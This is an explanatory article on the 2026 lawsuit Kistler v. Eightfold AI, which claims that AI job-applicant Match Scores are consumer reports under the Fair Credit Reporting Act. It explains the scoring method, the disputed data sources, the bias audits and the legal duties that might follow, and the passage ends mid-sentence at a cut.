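# Kistler v. Eightfold AI and the claim that AI hiring scores are consumer reports

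## What is the lawsuit about, and which laws does it invoke?

*Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc.* is an American lawsuit about software that scores job applicants. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik filed it in California on 20 January 2026, after applying unsuccessfully for jobs at large companies that use Eightfold's software to sort candidates. They argue that Eightfold's scores are "consumer reports", a legal category that includes credit reports and employment background checks. If they are right, Eightfold owed them the protections that the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 requires for such reports. Eightfold denies the allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the case.

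The FCRA is best known for regulating credit bureaus such as Equifax and TransUnion, which keep files on people's debts and sell them to lenders. It also covers companies that report on people to employers, such as firms that look up candidates' criminal records for a fee. The new question is whether it covers companies that sell an algorithm's estimate of a candidate.

Eightfold is a Delaware corporation based in Santa Clara, California, and its customers are employers. Kistler and Bhaumik say in their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) that it has more than 100 customers, including Microsoft, Morgan Stanley, Starbucks, BNY, PayPal, Chevron and Bayer. When a person applies through an employer's website, Eightfold's software compares the applicant with the job and produces a Match Score from 0 to 5, in half-point steps, which recruiters can use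 to rank candidates. The plaintiffs allege that employers typically read only the applications near the top and often discard the others before any human looks at them. Citing a 2023 New York Times article, they add that nearly two-thirds of companies with more than 5,000 employees use AI to screen out candidates, and that 38 percent use it to match and rank them.

The plaintiffs, Kistler and Bhaumik, accuse Eightfold of running a background-check business without the safeguards of one. They say it gathers information about applicants from well beyond the application form, turns it into an assessment, and sells the assessment to the company deciding whom to interview. An employer that orders an ordinary background check must first tell the applicant so in a separate document and get permission. Before rejecting the applicant because of what the check found, the employer must provide a copy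 so that the applicant can dispute any mistakes. Kistler and Bhaumik say none of this happened to them. "I deserve to know what's being collected about me," Kistler told The New York Times, in an interview quoted in the National Law Review.

Neither woman alleges that the software discriminated against her because of her sex, race, age or any disability. The law firm Epstein Becker Green, which advises employers, notes in its *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) that the theory does not depend on proving algorithmic bias. A Match Score could be accurate and even-handed, and Eightfold would still have broken the law if the score was a consumer report and the paperwork was missing. If the FCRA does not cover Eightfold, even a badly skewed score would not breach that Act, though other laws might apply.

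The two sides also disagree about what data Eightfold uses. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports the allegation that the company compiles data scraped from online sources, including social media profiles. The plaintiffs allege that it also uses location data, internet and device activity, and cookies. In a media statement quoted in *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, Eightfold said that it does "not scrape social media and the like" and that its platform runs on data "intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers". No court has made a finding on these claims.

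### The applicants and their lawyers

Kistler, who lives in Los Angeles, has a computer science degree from Ohio State University and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. Since 2022 she has applied for jobs at PayPal, Microsoft, Netflix and other companies that, the complaint alleges, use Eightfold. On or around 17 December 2025 she applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal, one of them on its Venmo payment service, but was not interviewed for either. She had applied through links with "eightfold.ai/careers" in the address.

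Bhaumik lives in Walnut Creek, so the suit began in the Contra Costa County court. She has degrees from Bryn Mawr College and the University of Pittsburgh and more than ten years of experience in project management. In July 2025 she applied to Microsoft to be a senior technical program manager for "Responsible AI" and received an automated rejection two days later. In December she applied for another Microsoft job, signing in through a site that she says Eightfold controlled, and was again unsuccessful.

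Both women can say firsthand that they did not receive a separate notice that a report was coming, a summary of their rights, or a copy of the report. Their claims about what Eightfold did with their data are weaker. They plead these "upon information and belief", which means they believe them but cannot yet vouch for them. They give no Match Score for either woman and identify no specific mistake in either profile. But they cannot quote from reports they have never seen, and that lack of access is their grievance. They infer from the missing notices that PayPal and Microsoft never gave Eightfold the assurances the FCRA requires. The inference is reasonable, though an employer could also have signed such an assurance and then ignored it.

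Outten & Golden, a law firm that acts for workers, and Towards Justice, a nonprofit based in Denver, represent the plaintiffs. One of the Outten & Golden lawyers, Jenny Yang, formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the laws against discrimination at work. Somewhat surprisingly, the lawsuit does not invoke those laws.

### Why Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act

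By the late 1960s, a sizeable US industry was collecting information on private people and selling it to lenders, insurers and employers. Senator William Proxmire, who introduced the bill in January 1969, described one company with dossiers on 45 million people and another that specialised in "deadbeats". According to the extracts in the complaint, the first company's files covered drinking, marital discord, adultery and a person's general reputation and morals, and most of the information came from conversations with neighbours.

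Such files could contain errors, and the people in them could not correct those errors because they did not know the files existed. The Senate report on the bill treated this as a matter of fair procedure, since a person who does not know that he was denied a loan, an insurance policy or a job over a credit report "has no opportunity to be confronted with the charges against him".

Members of Congress were already worried about computers. Proxmire said that data transmission was making personal information easier to obtain. In the debate of 1970, a member of Congress feared that computerised data banks would reduce a person's life and character to "impersonal 'blips' and keypunch holes in a stolid and unthinking machine", and could leave him unemployable without cause. Congress returned to the subject of employment when it amended the Act in 1996. The committee expressed concern in its report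 on that amendment that employers' access to reports might "unreasonably harm employees" if the reports contained errors. The Act now imposes duties that apply only when somebody uses a report for employment.

This history helps the plaintiffs, but perhaps less than they would like. Their lawyers chose the quotations, and the passages from the Senate report concern credit reports that reach an employer, not assessments made for one vacancy. When the Supreme Court summarized the Act's aims in *Safeco v. Burr* in 2007, it listed fair and accurate credit reporting, efficiency in the banking system and consumer privacy, and the first two concern lending. Congress evidently had secret files, computers and lost jobs in mind, but whether a Match Score is that sort of file depends on the Act's definitions.

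### The definitions

The FCRA applies to Eightfold only if the company is a "consumer reporting agency" and what it sends to employers is a "consumer report". Congress defined both terms in the Act, and each definition has separate elements, all of which must be present.

For a consumer report, under section 1681a(d)(1), the plaintiffs must show that:

1. there was a "written, oral, or other communication of any information";
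2. a consumer reporting agency made the communication;
3. the information bore on at least one of seven things, namely a person's creditworthiness, credit standing or credit capacity, or the person's character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living;
4. somebody used the information, expected to use it or collected it, at least in part, as "a factor in establishing the consumer's eligibility" for something;
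5. that something was personal credit or insurance, "employment purposes", or one of the other purposes that the Act authorises.

A report is for "employment purposes" when it is used to evaluate a person "for employment, promotion, reassignment or retention as an employee", so the term covers job applicants as well as current employees.

Much of the definition of a consumer report is broad. The information has to cover only one of the seven listed items, and "personal characteristics" is itself a broad term. The information also needs to be only a factor in the decision, so a score isn't excluded just because the recruiter reads the CV as well. However, the definition has exclusions, including one for information that concerns only dealings between the person and whoever is making the report. Epstein Becker Green expects that the court will have to decide whether that exclusion applies here.

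For a consumer reporting agency, under section 1681a(f), the plaintiffs must show that Eightfold:

1. is a "person", which in law includes a company;
2. works for fees or dues, or on a cooperative nonprofit basis;
3. regularly engages, wholly or partly, in "assembling or evaluating" credit information or other information on consumers;
4. does so "for the purpose of furnishing consumer reports to third parties";
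5. uses some means of interstate commerce to prepare or furnish the reports.

A company that sells its services to employers nationwide should easily meet the first, second and fifth of these. The third and fourth are harder to meet. A software supplier can argue that the employer does the assembling and evaluating, with a tool it has bought, and that no report passes to a third party if the information never leaves the employer's system. The plaintiffs can answer that Congress wrote "assembling *or* evaluating", so either is enough, and that Eightfold does both.

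The two definitions also depend on each other. Only a consumer reporting agency can issue a consumer report, and a company is such an agency only if its purpose is to furnish consumer reports. Kistler and Bhaumik therefore have to show both that Eightfold is an agency and that its assessments are consumer reports. Eightfold needs to win on only one of these points, no matter how intimate its assessments are or how much data it assembles.

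### Three claims and two proposed classes

In the first claim, under the federal FCRA, Kistler and Bhaumik allege that Eightfold supplied reports for employment purposes without first getting the employer's certification. In this certification, the employer states that it has told the applicant about the report and has the applicant's permission, that it will let the applicant see and dispute the report before any rejection, and that it will not use the report to break equal employment laws. They also allege that Eightfold did not notify employers of their responsibilities under the FCRA, and did not take reasonable steps to keep forbidden information out of its reports or to make sure that only permitted users got them. They allege that these breaches were wilful, which matters mainly for the damages.

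The certification requirement explains why Kistler and Bhaumik have sued Eightfold and not PayPal or Microsoft. The employer must take most of the steps an applicant would notice: giving a separate notice, asking for permission, and providing a copy of the report before a rejection. But the plaintiffs argue that Congress made the consumer reporting agency responsible for withholding a report until the employer promises to comply, and that Eightfold let its customers skip the other steps by never asking for that promise.

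The second claim rests on California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) of 1975. The state legislature was responding to concerns similar to those behind the federal law, but made some of the duties stricter. For example, the notice to the applicant must include the reporting agency's name and contact information. The plaintiffs largely repeat their federal allegations that Eightfold did not obtain certifications, check who was using the reports and why, or follow the procedures for notice and dispute.

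The plaintiffs bring their third claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices and lets plaintiffs use a breach of another statute as the unlawful practice. This claim depends heavily on the first two. The plaintiffs also argue that Eightfold gained an unfair advantage over competitors that comply with the law.

Kistler and Bhaumik want to sue on behalf of other applicants and have proposed two classes, which still need a judge's certification. The nationwide class, for the FCRA claim, would cover every US resident who applied for a job in the United States and was assessed by Eightfold's tools as part of the application, going back as far as the time limits for suing allow. The California class, for the two state claims, would cover California residents in the same position.

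Neither class definition requires that the applicant was rejected. Someone who scored 5 and got the job would belong to the class, as would someone who scored 1 and heard nothing. This fits the plaintiffs' theory that the wrong lies in issuing the report without the safeguards. They also treat a low score or ranking as an adverse action in itself, separate from any rejection that follows. They say only that each class has more than 100 people and that the true figure is in Eightfold's records. Given the size of the customers they name, it is presumably far higher.

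### The case so far

The parties have spent 2026 on preliminary questions.

- 20 January 2026: Kistler and Bhaumik filed the suit in the Superior Court of Contra Costa County. National Law Review's *Scoring Applicants?* (2026) gives the case number as C26-00214.
- 2 March 2026: Eightfold moved the case to the federal court for the Northern District of California. A defendant may do this when a claim arises under a federal statute, as the first claim does. The exact day comes only from AI CERTs, a website on AI training and certification. The law firm Akin, in its *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), confirms the move without dating it and gives the federal case number, 3:26-cv-1768.
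- 20 April 2026: the legal news service MLex reported, in *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), that the company had filed a motion to dismiss. Eightfold argued that it makes software which employers build into their own systems for internal use, and that it is not a consumer reporting agency.
- 9 July 2026: by this date both sides had filed all their written arguments on the motion.
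- 4 August 2026: Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard oral argument.

The last two dates come from Epstein Becker Green, who were writing in about September 2026. At that point the judge had not ruled.

The pending motion to dismiss could end the case without resolving the factual dispute. In ruling on it, Judge Gonzalez Rogers must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decide only whether they would then have a legal claim. If the judge lets the suit proceed, the plaintiffs will still have to prove that Eightfold gathered the information they allege.

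## How does Eightfold score applicants, and with what data?

Eightfold has described its scoring software in an engineering article, a notice for New York City's rules on hiring tools, a privacy policy, a patent and a research paper. Kistler and Bhaumik build much of their case from these documents, so the two sides largely agree on how the software calculates a Match Score. They disagree about what information goes into it. The documents do not settle that question, partly because they are inconsistent with one another.

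### From application to score

Eightfold AI's *AI-powered talent matching*, by an engineer on the company's platform team, explains the score calculation in three steps. The plaintiffs' *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* repeats these steps.

Eightfold's software first turns the CV and the job description into embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Eightfold gets its embeddings from existing language models, then shortens them with models it trained on its own employment data. The software can then match people to jobs even when the wording differs. For example, the engineer says that a machine learning engineer at a financial technology company and a data scientist at an insurance firm may do similar work.

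In the second step the software calculates features, which are separate measurements of how well the candidate fits the job. Many of them compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and |a| is the length of a list, the square root of the sum of its squares. A result of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. The main features cover:

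- skills, both across the whole career and in recent jobs only, so that somebody who last used a skill eight years ago gets less credit for it;
- job titles, including the title that the candidate will probably hold next, which the software predicts with a model that Eightfold trained on hundreds of millions of career histories;
- employers, including a prediction of the company that the candidate will probably join next (in Eightfold's embeddings Google lies close to Microsoft and a long way from KFC);
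- similarity to the hiring manager and to "ideal candidates", typically successful past or present employees whom the recruiter can add as examples.

The third step combines hundreds of such features into one prediction. Eightfold does this with supervised learning, which fits a model to past examples with known answers so that it can predict the answer for a new case. Each example pairs a candidate with a job, and the answer is the outcome of the application. Eightfold says it trained the model on at least tens of millions of these pairs, using the features as they stood at the time. The software converts the prediction to the Match Score's half-point scale and shows it to the recruiter as a star rating.

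Eightfold says it ranks candidates by "likelihood of success", a phrase that the plaintiffs quote. A high score is largely a forecast of what recruiters will do, although the phrase naturally suggests success in the job. The engineer says that the formula favours candidates "likely to engage and succeed at securing the job", and he lists applying, advancing and getting hired as outcomes. The only other outcome he mentions is who "thrived in similar roles", and he does not explain how Eightfold measures thriving.

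The prediction of the next employer is even odder. Eightfold calls this feature "hireability", and it predicts whether a person will join a company like the one that is hiring. Applicants have already shown interest in joining by applying, so the prediction makes more sense for people a recruiter is thinking of approaching.

### An invented applicant

Suppose an applicant named Ana wants to be a senior financial analyst at a bank. The numbers in this example are made up because Eightfold doesn't publish its exact formula or the weights in its model.

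A simplified skill embedding might have only two numbers, one for financial modelling and one for programming. Real embeddings have many more, and the individual numbers don't have such clear meanings. In this example, the job is (4, 3) and Ana's whole career is (3, 4). Both have a length of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the cosine similarity is (4×3 + 3×4) ÷ (5×5) = 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96, a very close match. But for the past few years Ana has worked for a chain of shops, and the software has recorded only programming there. Her recent skills are (0, 5), and their similarity to the job is only 15 ÷ 25 = 0.60.

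| Feature | What the software compares | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| All skills | Ana's whole career with the job | 0.96 |
| Recent skills | Ana's latest job with the job on offer | 0.60 |
| Current title | "Data analyst" with "senior financial analyst" | 0.65 |
| Predicted next title | "Senior data analyst" with "senior financial analyst" | 0.60 |
| Past employers | An accountancy firm and a retailer with the bank | 0.40 |
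| Predicted next employer | Another retailer with the bank | 0.30 |
| Ideal candidates | Ana with two of the bank's best analysts | 0.80 |

Suppose the model estimates from all this that Ana has a 62 percent chance of success. If the software simply multiplied that by five, she would get 3.1, which rounds to 3. A recruiter who sorts applicants by score and stops reading at 3.5 would never open her application, even though she has the skills and resembles the people who do the job well.

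Eightfold AI's *Eightfold Matching Model* (2025), its notice for New York City, says that recruiters can view candidates in any order and hire anyone they choose. It also says that a Match Score is not a general rating of a person, because Ana's score would change with the job. The argument over what a consumer report is includes whether a score for one job can still describe Ana in the legal sense.

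According to the same notice, the employer can see the score and short explanations of how relevant the candidate's skills, past work and job titles are. An applicant who uploads a CV to a careers site that runs on Eightfold instead sees a selection of jobs that may suit her.

### What goes into the score?

Eightfold's fullest public denial came from its spokesman Kurt Foeller in HR Brew's *AI-powered hiring platform Eightfold AI faces lawsuit over hiring data* (2026). He said that the company does not scrape social media or "personal web history", and that its platform uses only data from candidates and customers. Eightfold later said in a court brief, summarised in MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), that it does not compile dossiers on applicants from third-party sources or sell reports.

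This denial is hard to judge as a whole because the plaintiffs' allegations cover four kinds of data: what the applicant submits, what the employer holds, what outside sources provide about the applicant, and what Eightfold uses only to train its models.

Eightfold and the plaintiffs agree that the score uses what the applicant submits, including work history, education, skills and the wording of the CV. They disagree about data that an applicant hands over without meaning to. In its *Privacy policy* (2024), in the version dated 31 December 2024, Eightfold says that it may receive login patterns, cookies and device information when a person uses its services. So it admits collecting some of the device and internet data that the plaintiffs complain of. It does not admit using them to score anybody, and it does not list them among the model inputs in its New York notice. Almost every website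 collects such data to keep people logged in and to count visitors. The plaintiffs would have to show that the data reached the model, which so far they have only alleged.

Data from the employer are not very controversial either. They include the job description, the recruiter's choice of ideal candidates, and records from the employer's applicant-tracking and personnel systems. Under the contract terms in Eightfold AI's *Data Processing Addendum*, the employer is the "controller" of personal data that Eightfold handles on its behalf, and Eightfold is only the "processor". Those labels come from data protection law and fit Eightfold's description of itself as a software supplier, but they don't show where the data came from.

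#### Outside information about the applicant

The dispute is mostly about information on a particular applicant that neither the applicant nor the employer wrote. The plaintiffs make two rather different allegations about this information, and the evidence is stronger for one than for the other.

The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold adds professional information from public sources. They reproduce a figure from an Eightfold patent, number 12,141,757, on predicting which candidates are most likely to be hired and to succeed, though the product may do less than the patent describes. They also list data that they say Eightfold uses, including blogs, publications, conferences and past job applications, and they say it makes predictions about a candidate's "personality and future". Eightfold's engineer confirms that the software predicts a candidate's next title and employer, but he describes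 nothing that measures personality.

Eightfold's own statements give this allegation better support than the patent does. According to its New York notice, if an employer has connected Eightfold to LinkedIn Recruiter, a service for finding candidates on LinkedIn, the inputs to the model may include career information from LinkedIn. This is the clearest admission in any of the documents, because it concerns the inputs to the Match Score itself. The privacy policy goes further in some respects:

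- Eightfold obtains information about "potential job candidates" from sites such as LinkedIn, Stack Overflow and GitHub when customers instruct it to. (The last two are websites for programmers.)
- In another passage, which does not mention instructions from customers, Eightfold says that it may obtain such information from companies that collect data commercially and from publicly available sources.
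- It may use data from public sources for several purposes, one of which is "ensuring candidate job profiles are up to date".

This may be consistent with the statement that the platform uses only data from candidates and customers, if LinkedIn data count as "provided by" an employer who has switched on the connection. Eightfold also told HR Brew that it collects "data authorized by our customers under contract". That category is wider, because an employer can authorise Eightfold to fetch data that the employer has never had.

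The plaintiffs have yet to show that Eightfold added outside data to their files after they applied. Eightfold says it gathers outside data to help customers find suitable people, many of whom will not have applied for anything. The passage about keeping profiles up to date suggests that Eightfold may also add such data to applicants' files, but Eightfold does not say there for which customers or how often. It is also not known whether PayPal or Microsoft had connected LinkedIn Recruiter when Kistler and Bhaumik applied. How much this matters legally depends on the test for a consumer reporting agency.

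However, the consultancy BLDS, which tested the software for one large customer, the bank Morgan Stanley, states in its *Bias Audit of Morgan Stanley’s Use of Eightfold Model for Scoring Applicants* (2025) that the model has two inputs, a job description and a CV. Morgan Stanley may well use no outside data. But BLDS described the model only at a high level, as background to a statistical test, and left out the ideal candidates and the hiring manager, which Eightfold includes in its own account of the model.

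#### Social media, location and inferences

More seriously, the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold also uses social media profiles, location data and internet activity to build a picture of an applicant's behaviour and attitudes. They plead this only "upon information and belief" for Kistler's own applications, and the documents support it less well than the plaintiffs suggest.

The complaint quotes Eightfold's privacy policy on inferences that reflect a person's "preferences, characteristics, predispositions, behavior, attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes", and alleges that Eightfold collects this information and uses it to evaluate people for employment. In the December 2024 version of the policy, however, the passage appears in a table that Eightfold provides under California's privacy law, and the example beside it concerns "job positions at Eightfold". Eightfold also says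 there that this part of the policy does not cover its work for customers. The entry on location data concerns only people who apply to work at Eightfold and choose to share their location while searching its vacancies.

The plaintiffs do not date the version they quote, so they may have relied on a later one with different wording. If they used the December 2024 version, they presented a description of how Eightfold hires its own staff as a description of how it scores other employers' applicants. That may not matter on the motion to dismiss, but the description would be weak evidence at trial.

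But the policy does not entirely settle the matter in Eightfold's favor. Under the heading "Collection via social media", Eightfold says it may collect users' profiles, posts and comments, along with the time and place of a post. This passage is also in the California part of the policy, which suggests that it too concerns Eightfold's own business. Yet Eightfold adds that what it receives depends partly on permissions from "customers and users of these platforms", and it is unclear whether those customers include employers. Eightfold also says it gets the data through the platforms' APIs, the official channels through which one program requests data from another. This is not scraping in the usual sense, so a company could truthfully deny that it scrapes social media and still hold a good deal of social media data.

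A record of the inputs behind one of Kistler's scores at PayPal would settle most of this, but Kistler doesn't have one. Foeller told HR Brew that candidates can view and correct errors, but in its privacy policy Eightfold tells applicants to send such requests to the employer and says it cannot respond to them directly. Applicants who can edit an uploaded CV can correct some mistakes, but they cannot correct an outdated job title from another website unless they know it is there, and the plaintiffs say applicants cannot see outside data at all.

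#### Data that only train the model

Eightfold advertises that it trains its models on data about other people's careers. In marketing material quoted by the plaintiffs, the company claims to have more than 1.5 billion "global data points" and the profiles of more than a billion people. The material names LinkedIn, GitHub and the business directories Hoovers and Crunchbase among its public sources. An older article by NVIDIA, whose chips Eightfold used, describes a neural network that Eightfold trained on millions of public profiles and on information about who was getting hired.

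The parties disagree about what happens to an applicant's data afterwards. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold keeps the data and can use them to evaluate other people for unrelated jobs, or the same person for a later one. Eightfold says in its policy that it anonymises personal data before using them to build, train or test its model, and that its contracts with customers determine how long it keeps the data it handles for them. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can train on anonymised copies while the originals remain in the customer's account.

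Training data affect a score differently from the other three kinds of data. If the model has learned from a million careers that people who work for retailers seldom move to banks, Ana's score falls even if every fact in her file is correct, and she could not dispute it by pointing to a mistake about herself. Kistler and Bhaumik nevertheless count data from "millions of other individuals' resumes and profiles" as part of what Eightfold gathered to report on Kistler. That stretches the idea of a report about a person, though it may help them show that Eightfold "evaluates" information as a business.

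### How accurate is the score?

The plaintiffs cite *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) for its statement that Eightfold trained Match Score on hiring data. The paper, whose four authors all worked for Eightfold, also contains the most detailed public test of the score's accuracy. It compares Match Score with nine general-purpose language models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek.

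The study used roughly 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. A pair counted as a success if the candidate had, for example, reached an on-site interview, received an offer or been hired. Software removed names, locations and contact details from the CVs, and each model then rated the candidate's fit for the job. The language models were given a written prompt but no training for the task.

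The main measure of accuracy was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen successful candidate higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Match Score reached 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the best language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 v2. Match Score was only slightly ahead on another measure, F1, with 0.753 to GPT-4.1's 0.749. F1 combines the share of selected candidates who were successful with the share of successful candidates the model selected.

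A clear advantage in ranking is still useful, but the comparison favoured Match Score because Eightfold had trained it to predict this kind of outcome, while the language models had only general instructions. All nine language models are also old by now, and newer ones might do better. More fundamentally, the test measures agreement with recruiters. If recruiters passed over good people, the test would count a model as correct for passing over the same people.

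The test may also be partly circular. The pairs came from Eightfold's own audit data, so recruiters may have seen the Match Scores before deciding whom to interview. If so, the scores would have influenced the outcomes they were tested against. Anzenberg and colleagues do not mention this as a limitation.

In the paper, Match Score had only a redacted CV and information about the job, so it evidently works well without social media posts, location or device data. This helps Eightfold because it makes it less likely that the company needs such data, though it does not show what the software receives when a real person applies to PayPal.

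### The bias tests

Anzenberg and colleagues also tested for bias, and here outside firms have done similar work. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers to have certain automated hiring tools audited every year. Auditors calculate a "scoring rate" for each group, the share of its members who score above the median for all candidates. They then calculate an impact ratio:

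impact ratio = the group's scoring rate ÷ the scoring rate of the highest-scoring group

If 60 percent of women and 57 percent of men score above the median, the ratio for men is 57 ÷ 60 = 0.95. Under US federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 is generally a warning sign of discrimination.

Eightfold AI's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026) contains the latest audit of the company's model. The auditing firm BABL AI prepared it, along with the earlier audits in BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) and *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025). The BLDS audit covers only Morgan Stanley, from June 2024 to May 2025. The table gives the lowest ratio that each source reports.

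| Test | Size | By sex | By race or ethnicity | By both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anzenberg and colleagues | About 10,000 pairs | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| BLDS, for Morgan Stanley | 956,931 applications | 0.963 | 0.926 | 0.869 |
| Eightfold AI, audit by BABL AI | 23.8 million assessments by sex, 15.5 million by race | 0.962 | 0.938 | 0.880 |

Every figure is above 0.80. At Morgan Stanley, white women had the lowest combined ratio. In the BABL AI audit, Asian women had the lowest, with white men just above them. The language models in the Eightfold paper did much worse than Match Score on race, and even the best of them, DeepSeek R1, had a ratio as low as 0.809. GPT-4o treated men and women more equally than Match Score did, with a ratio of 0.997.

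BLDS thought the city's method was too crude because it pools applicants across all jobs. If one group applies more often for jobs where everyone scores low, the pooled figures will show a gap even when the model scores the groups alike within each job. So BLDS repeated the calculation with a separate median for each job, and the lowest ratio rose from 0.869 to 0.924.

These results are good for Eightfold, but two of the sources leave small groups out of their headline figures. Anzenberg and colleagues give 0.906 as the lowest combined ratio for Match Score, but their detailed results include 0.897 for Native American men, a group they did count when giving GPT-4o's lowest ratio. BLDS excluded Native American and Pacific Islander applicants, as the city allows for groups below 2 percent of the data, and listed their scoring rates separately. Dividing those rates by the highest rate, 39.3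 percent for Asian men, gives about 0.79 for Native American women and just under 0.80 for Pacific Islander women. The data included only 525 Native American women and 175 Pacific Islander women, so the shortfall could easily be chance. But BLDS's statement that the ratios for all categories are above 0.80 is true only of the categories it kept.

Missing data are a larger problem. About 47 percent of the Morgan Stanley applications came from people whose race or ethnicity BLDS did not know. In the BABL AI audit, the share was about 85 percent, and the sex of about three-quarters of the candidates was unknown. People who decline to answer such questions may differ from those who answer. Eightfold also ran the 2026 tests itself, in January, and BABL AI then audited them. Morgan Stanley hired BLDS through its outside lawyers and supplied the records.

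Perhaps the most important limitation is the choice of the median as the cutoff. An employer with 500 applicants for one job will interview far fewer than 250 of them. Two groups could pass the median equally often and still differ greatly in how often they score 4.5 or 5. A busy recruiter looks at those scores first, but the published ratios do not cover them.

### Why these tests cannot show that one applicant's data are correct

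Eightfold could pass all of these audits and still have the wrong information about Ana. The software recorded only programming in her latest job, but suppose her CV also mentions three years of financial modelling there. With the right information, the model might have given her a 74 percent chance, which converts to 3.7 stars and rounds to 3.5. In that case, the omission lowered her score by half a star, and this recruiter didn't read her application as a result.

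An audit would not detect this, because impact ratios compare the rates at which groups score above a cut-off. Suppose 60 percent of women and 57 percent of men score above it, a ratio of 0.95. If errors then push a tenth of those people in each group below the cut-off, the rates fall to 54 percent and 51.3 percent, but the ratio is still 0.95. An audit could reveal errors only if they affected one group more than another, and even then it would not identify the people affected.

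The accuracy test has a similar limitation. An AUC of 0.85 means that Match Score ranks an unsuccessful candidate above a successful one in about 15 percent of such pairs. Some of those errors may come from bad data and others from recruiters' unpredictable choices, but the AUC does not show how many come from each. Anzenberg and colleagues gave every model the same processed CVs and did not check whether the CVs were accurate. BLDS also did not compare Morgan Stanley's records with the applicants' real careers, since Local Law 144 does not require it.

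Ana is best placed to check her data against what she has actually done. She would need to see the profile behind her score, including anything from other websites, before the bank turned her down.

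## What would the law require if these scores were consumer reports?

If a Match Score were a consumer report, the bank, as the employer, would need Ana's written permission before seeing it and would have to give her a copy before turning her down because of it. Eightfold, as the consumer reporting agency, could not release the score until the bank certified that it was following the rules. Eightfold would also have to take reasonable care over accuracy and handle Ana's requests and disputes.

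### Before the employer sees the score

Under section 1681b(b)(2) of the U.S. Code (*Permissible purposes of consumer reports*), an employer may not obtain a report on an applicant until it has told her in writing that it might do so. The notice must be "clear and conspicuous", in a document that "consists solely of the disclosure". The applicant must also authorise the report in writing, which she can do on the same document.

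A line in a privacy policy would therefore not be enough. But the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, lets employers provide the disclosure along with other hiring papers as long as the disclosure itself is separate, according to CalChamber's guide for employers, *Obtaining Investigative Consumer Reports*. A separate page in an online application would probably meet this requirement.

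Congress wrote a looser rule for people who apply by post, telephone or computer for certain transport jobs, such as driving trucks. For them, spoken or electronic notice and consent are enough. Kistler and Bhaumik both applied online, but the rule does not cover jobs such as product manager at PayPal.

The employer would also have to certify that it has already made the disclosure and obtained permission, and what it will do if it decides to reject the applicant. If the software scores people as soon as they apply, the employer would have to handle disclosure and permission during the application itself.

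One certification may not be able to cover every applicant. Elsewhere in the same section, Congress allows a "general or specific certification" of the purpose for which an employer wants reports, but it does not repeat those words for the employment certification, in which the employer must confirm that it has complied "with respect to the consumer report". The audit of Morgan Stanley's use of Eightfold covered almost a million applications in a year, so if each one needed its own certification, the process would have to be automatic.

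At this stage, the agency must also give the employer a summary of the applicant's rights, either with the report or earlier. Under section 1681e(a) of the U.S. Code (*Compliance procedures*), it must have reasonable procedures for finding out who its customers are and why they want the reports, and it must make a reasonable effort to verify what new customers tell it. Section 1681e(d) also requires it to send customers a notice of their responsibilities. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator that administers the Act, prescribes the notice's content, so this is probably the easiest duty to meet.

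### Before a rejection

An employer that intends to reject an applicant wholly or partly because of a report must first give her a copy and a written description of her rights. If it rejects her for an unrelated reason, it does not have to give her a copy, though it still needed her permission to obtain the report.

Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* describes this as a right to review and correct the information before the employer decides. That is evidently the purpose, and a copy would be useless if the rejection followed a minute later. But the U.S. Code sets no waiting period and does not require the employer to keep the job open until a dispute is over. An employer that waited a week and then hired somebody else would probably comply.

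The plaintiffs' view that a low score is itself an adverse action does not fit this rule well. The employer must supply a copy of the report *before* the adverse action, and it cannot copy a score that does not exist yet. The argument works better if the adverse action is the employer's decision to leave the applicant off the shortlist because of her score. The bank would then have to give Ana a copy before its recruiter stopped reading at 3.5 stars, and do the same for every other applicant below that cutoff.

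### Accuracy, access and disputes

The agency's other duties continue for as long as it prepares reports and keeps files. Under section 1681e(b), it must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" of the information about the person. This is a duty of care, so an agency can issue a mistaken report without breaking the law. The duty covers errors like Ana's missing years of financial modelling. It is harder to say whether a prediction can be inaccurate in the same sense.

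An applicant can also ask to see her file. Section 1681g requires the agency to disclose what the file contains, where the information came from, and which employers obtained a report in the past two years. This would let Ana find an outdated job title that Eightfold had taken from another website.

But she might not be able to see her score this way. The U.S. Code exempts "credit scores or any other risk scores or predictors" from the information that an agency must disclose on request. Eightfold could reasonably call a Match Score a predictor, and the plaintiffs quote its statement that the model "predicts the match" between a candidate and a job. The plaintiffs could answer that Congress meant predictors of *risk*, such as the chance that a borrower will default. The exemption does not apply to the copy that an employer must provide before a rejection, so Ana might get her score from the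 bank and not from Eightfold.

If she found a mistake, she could dispute it under section 1681i, which the U.S. Code sets out in detail:

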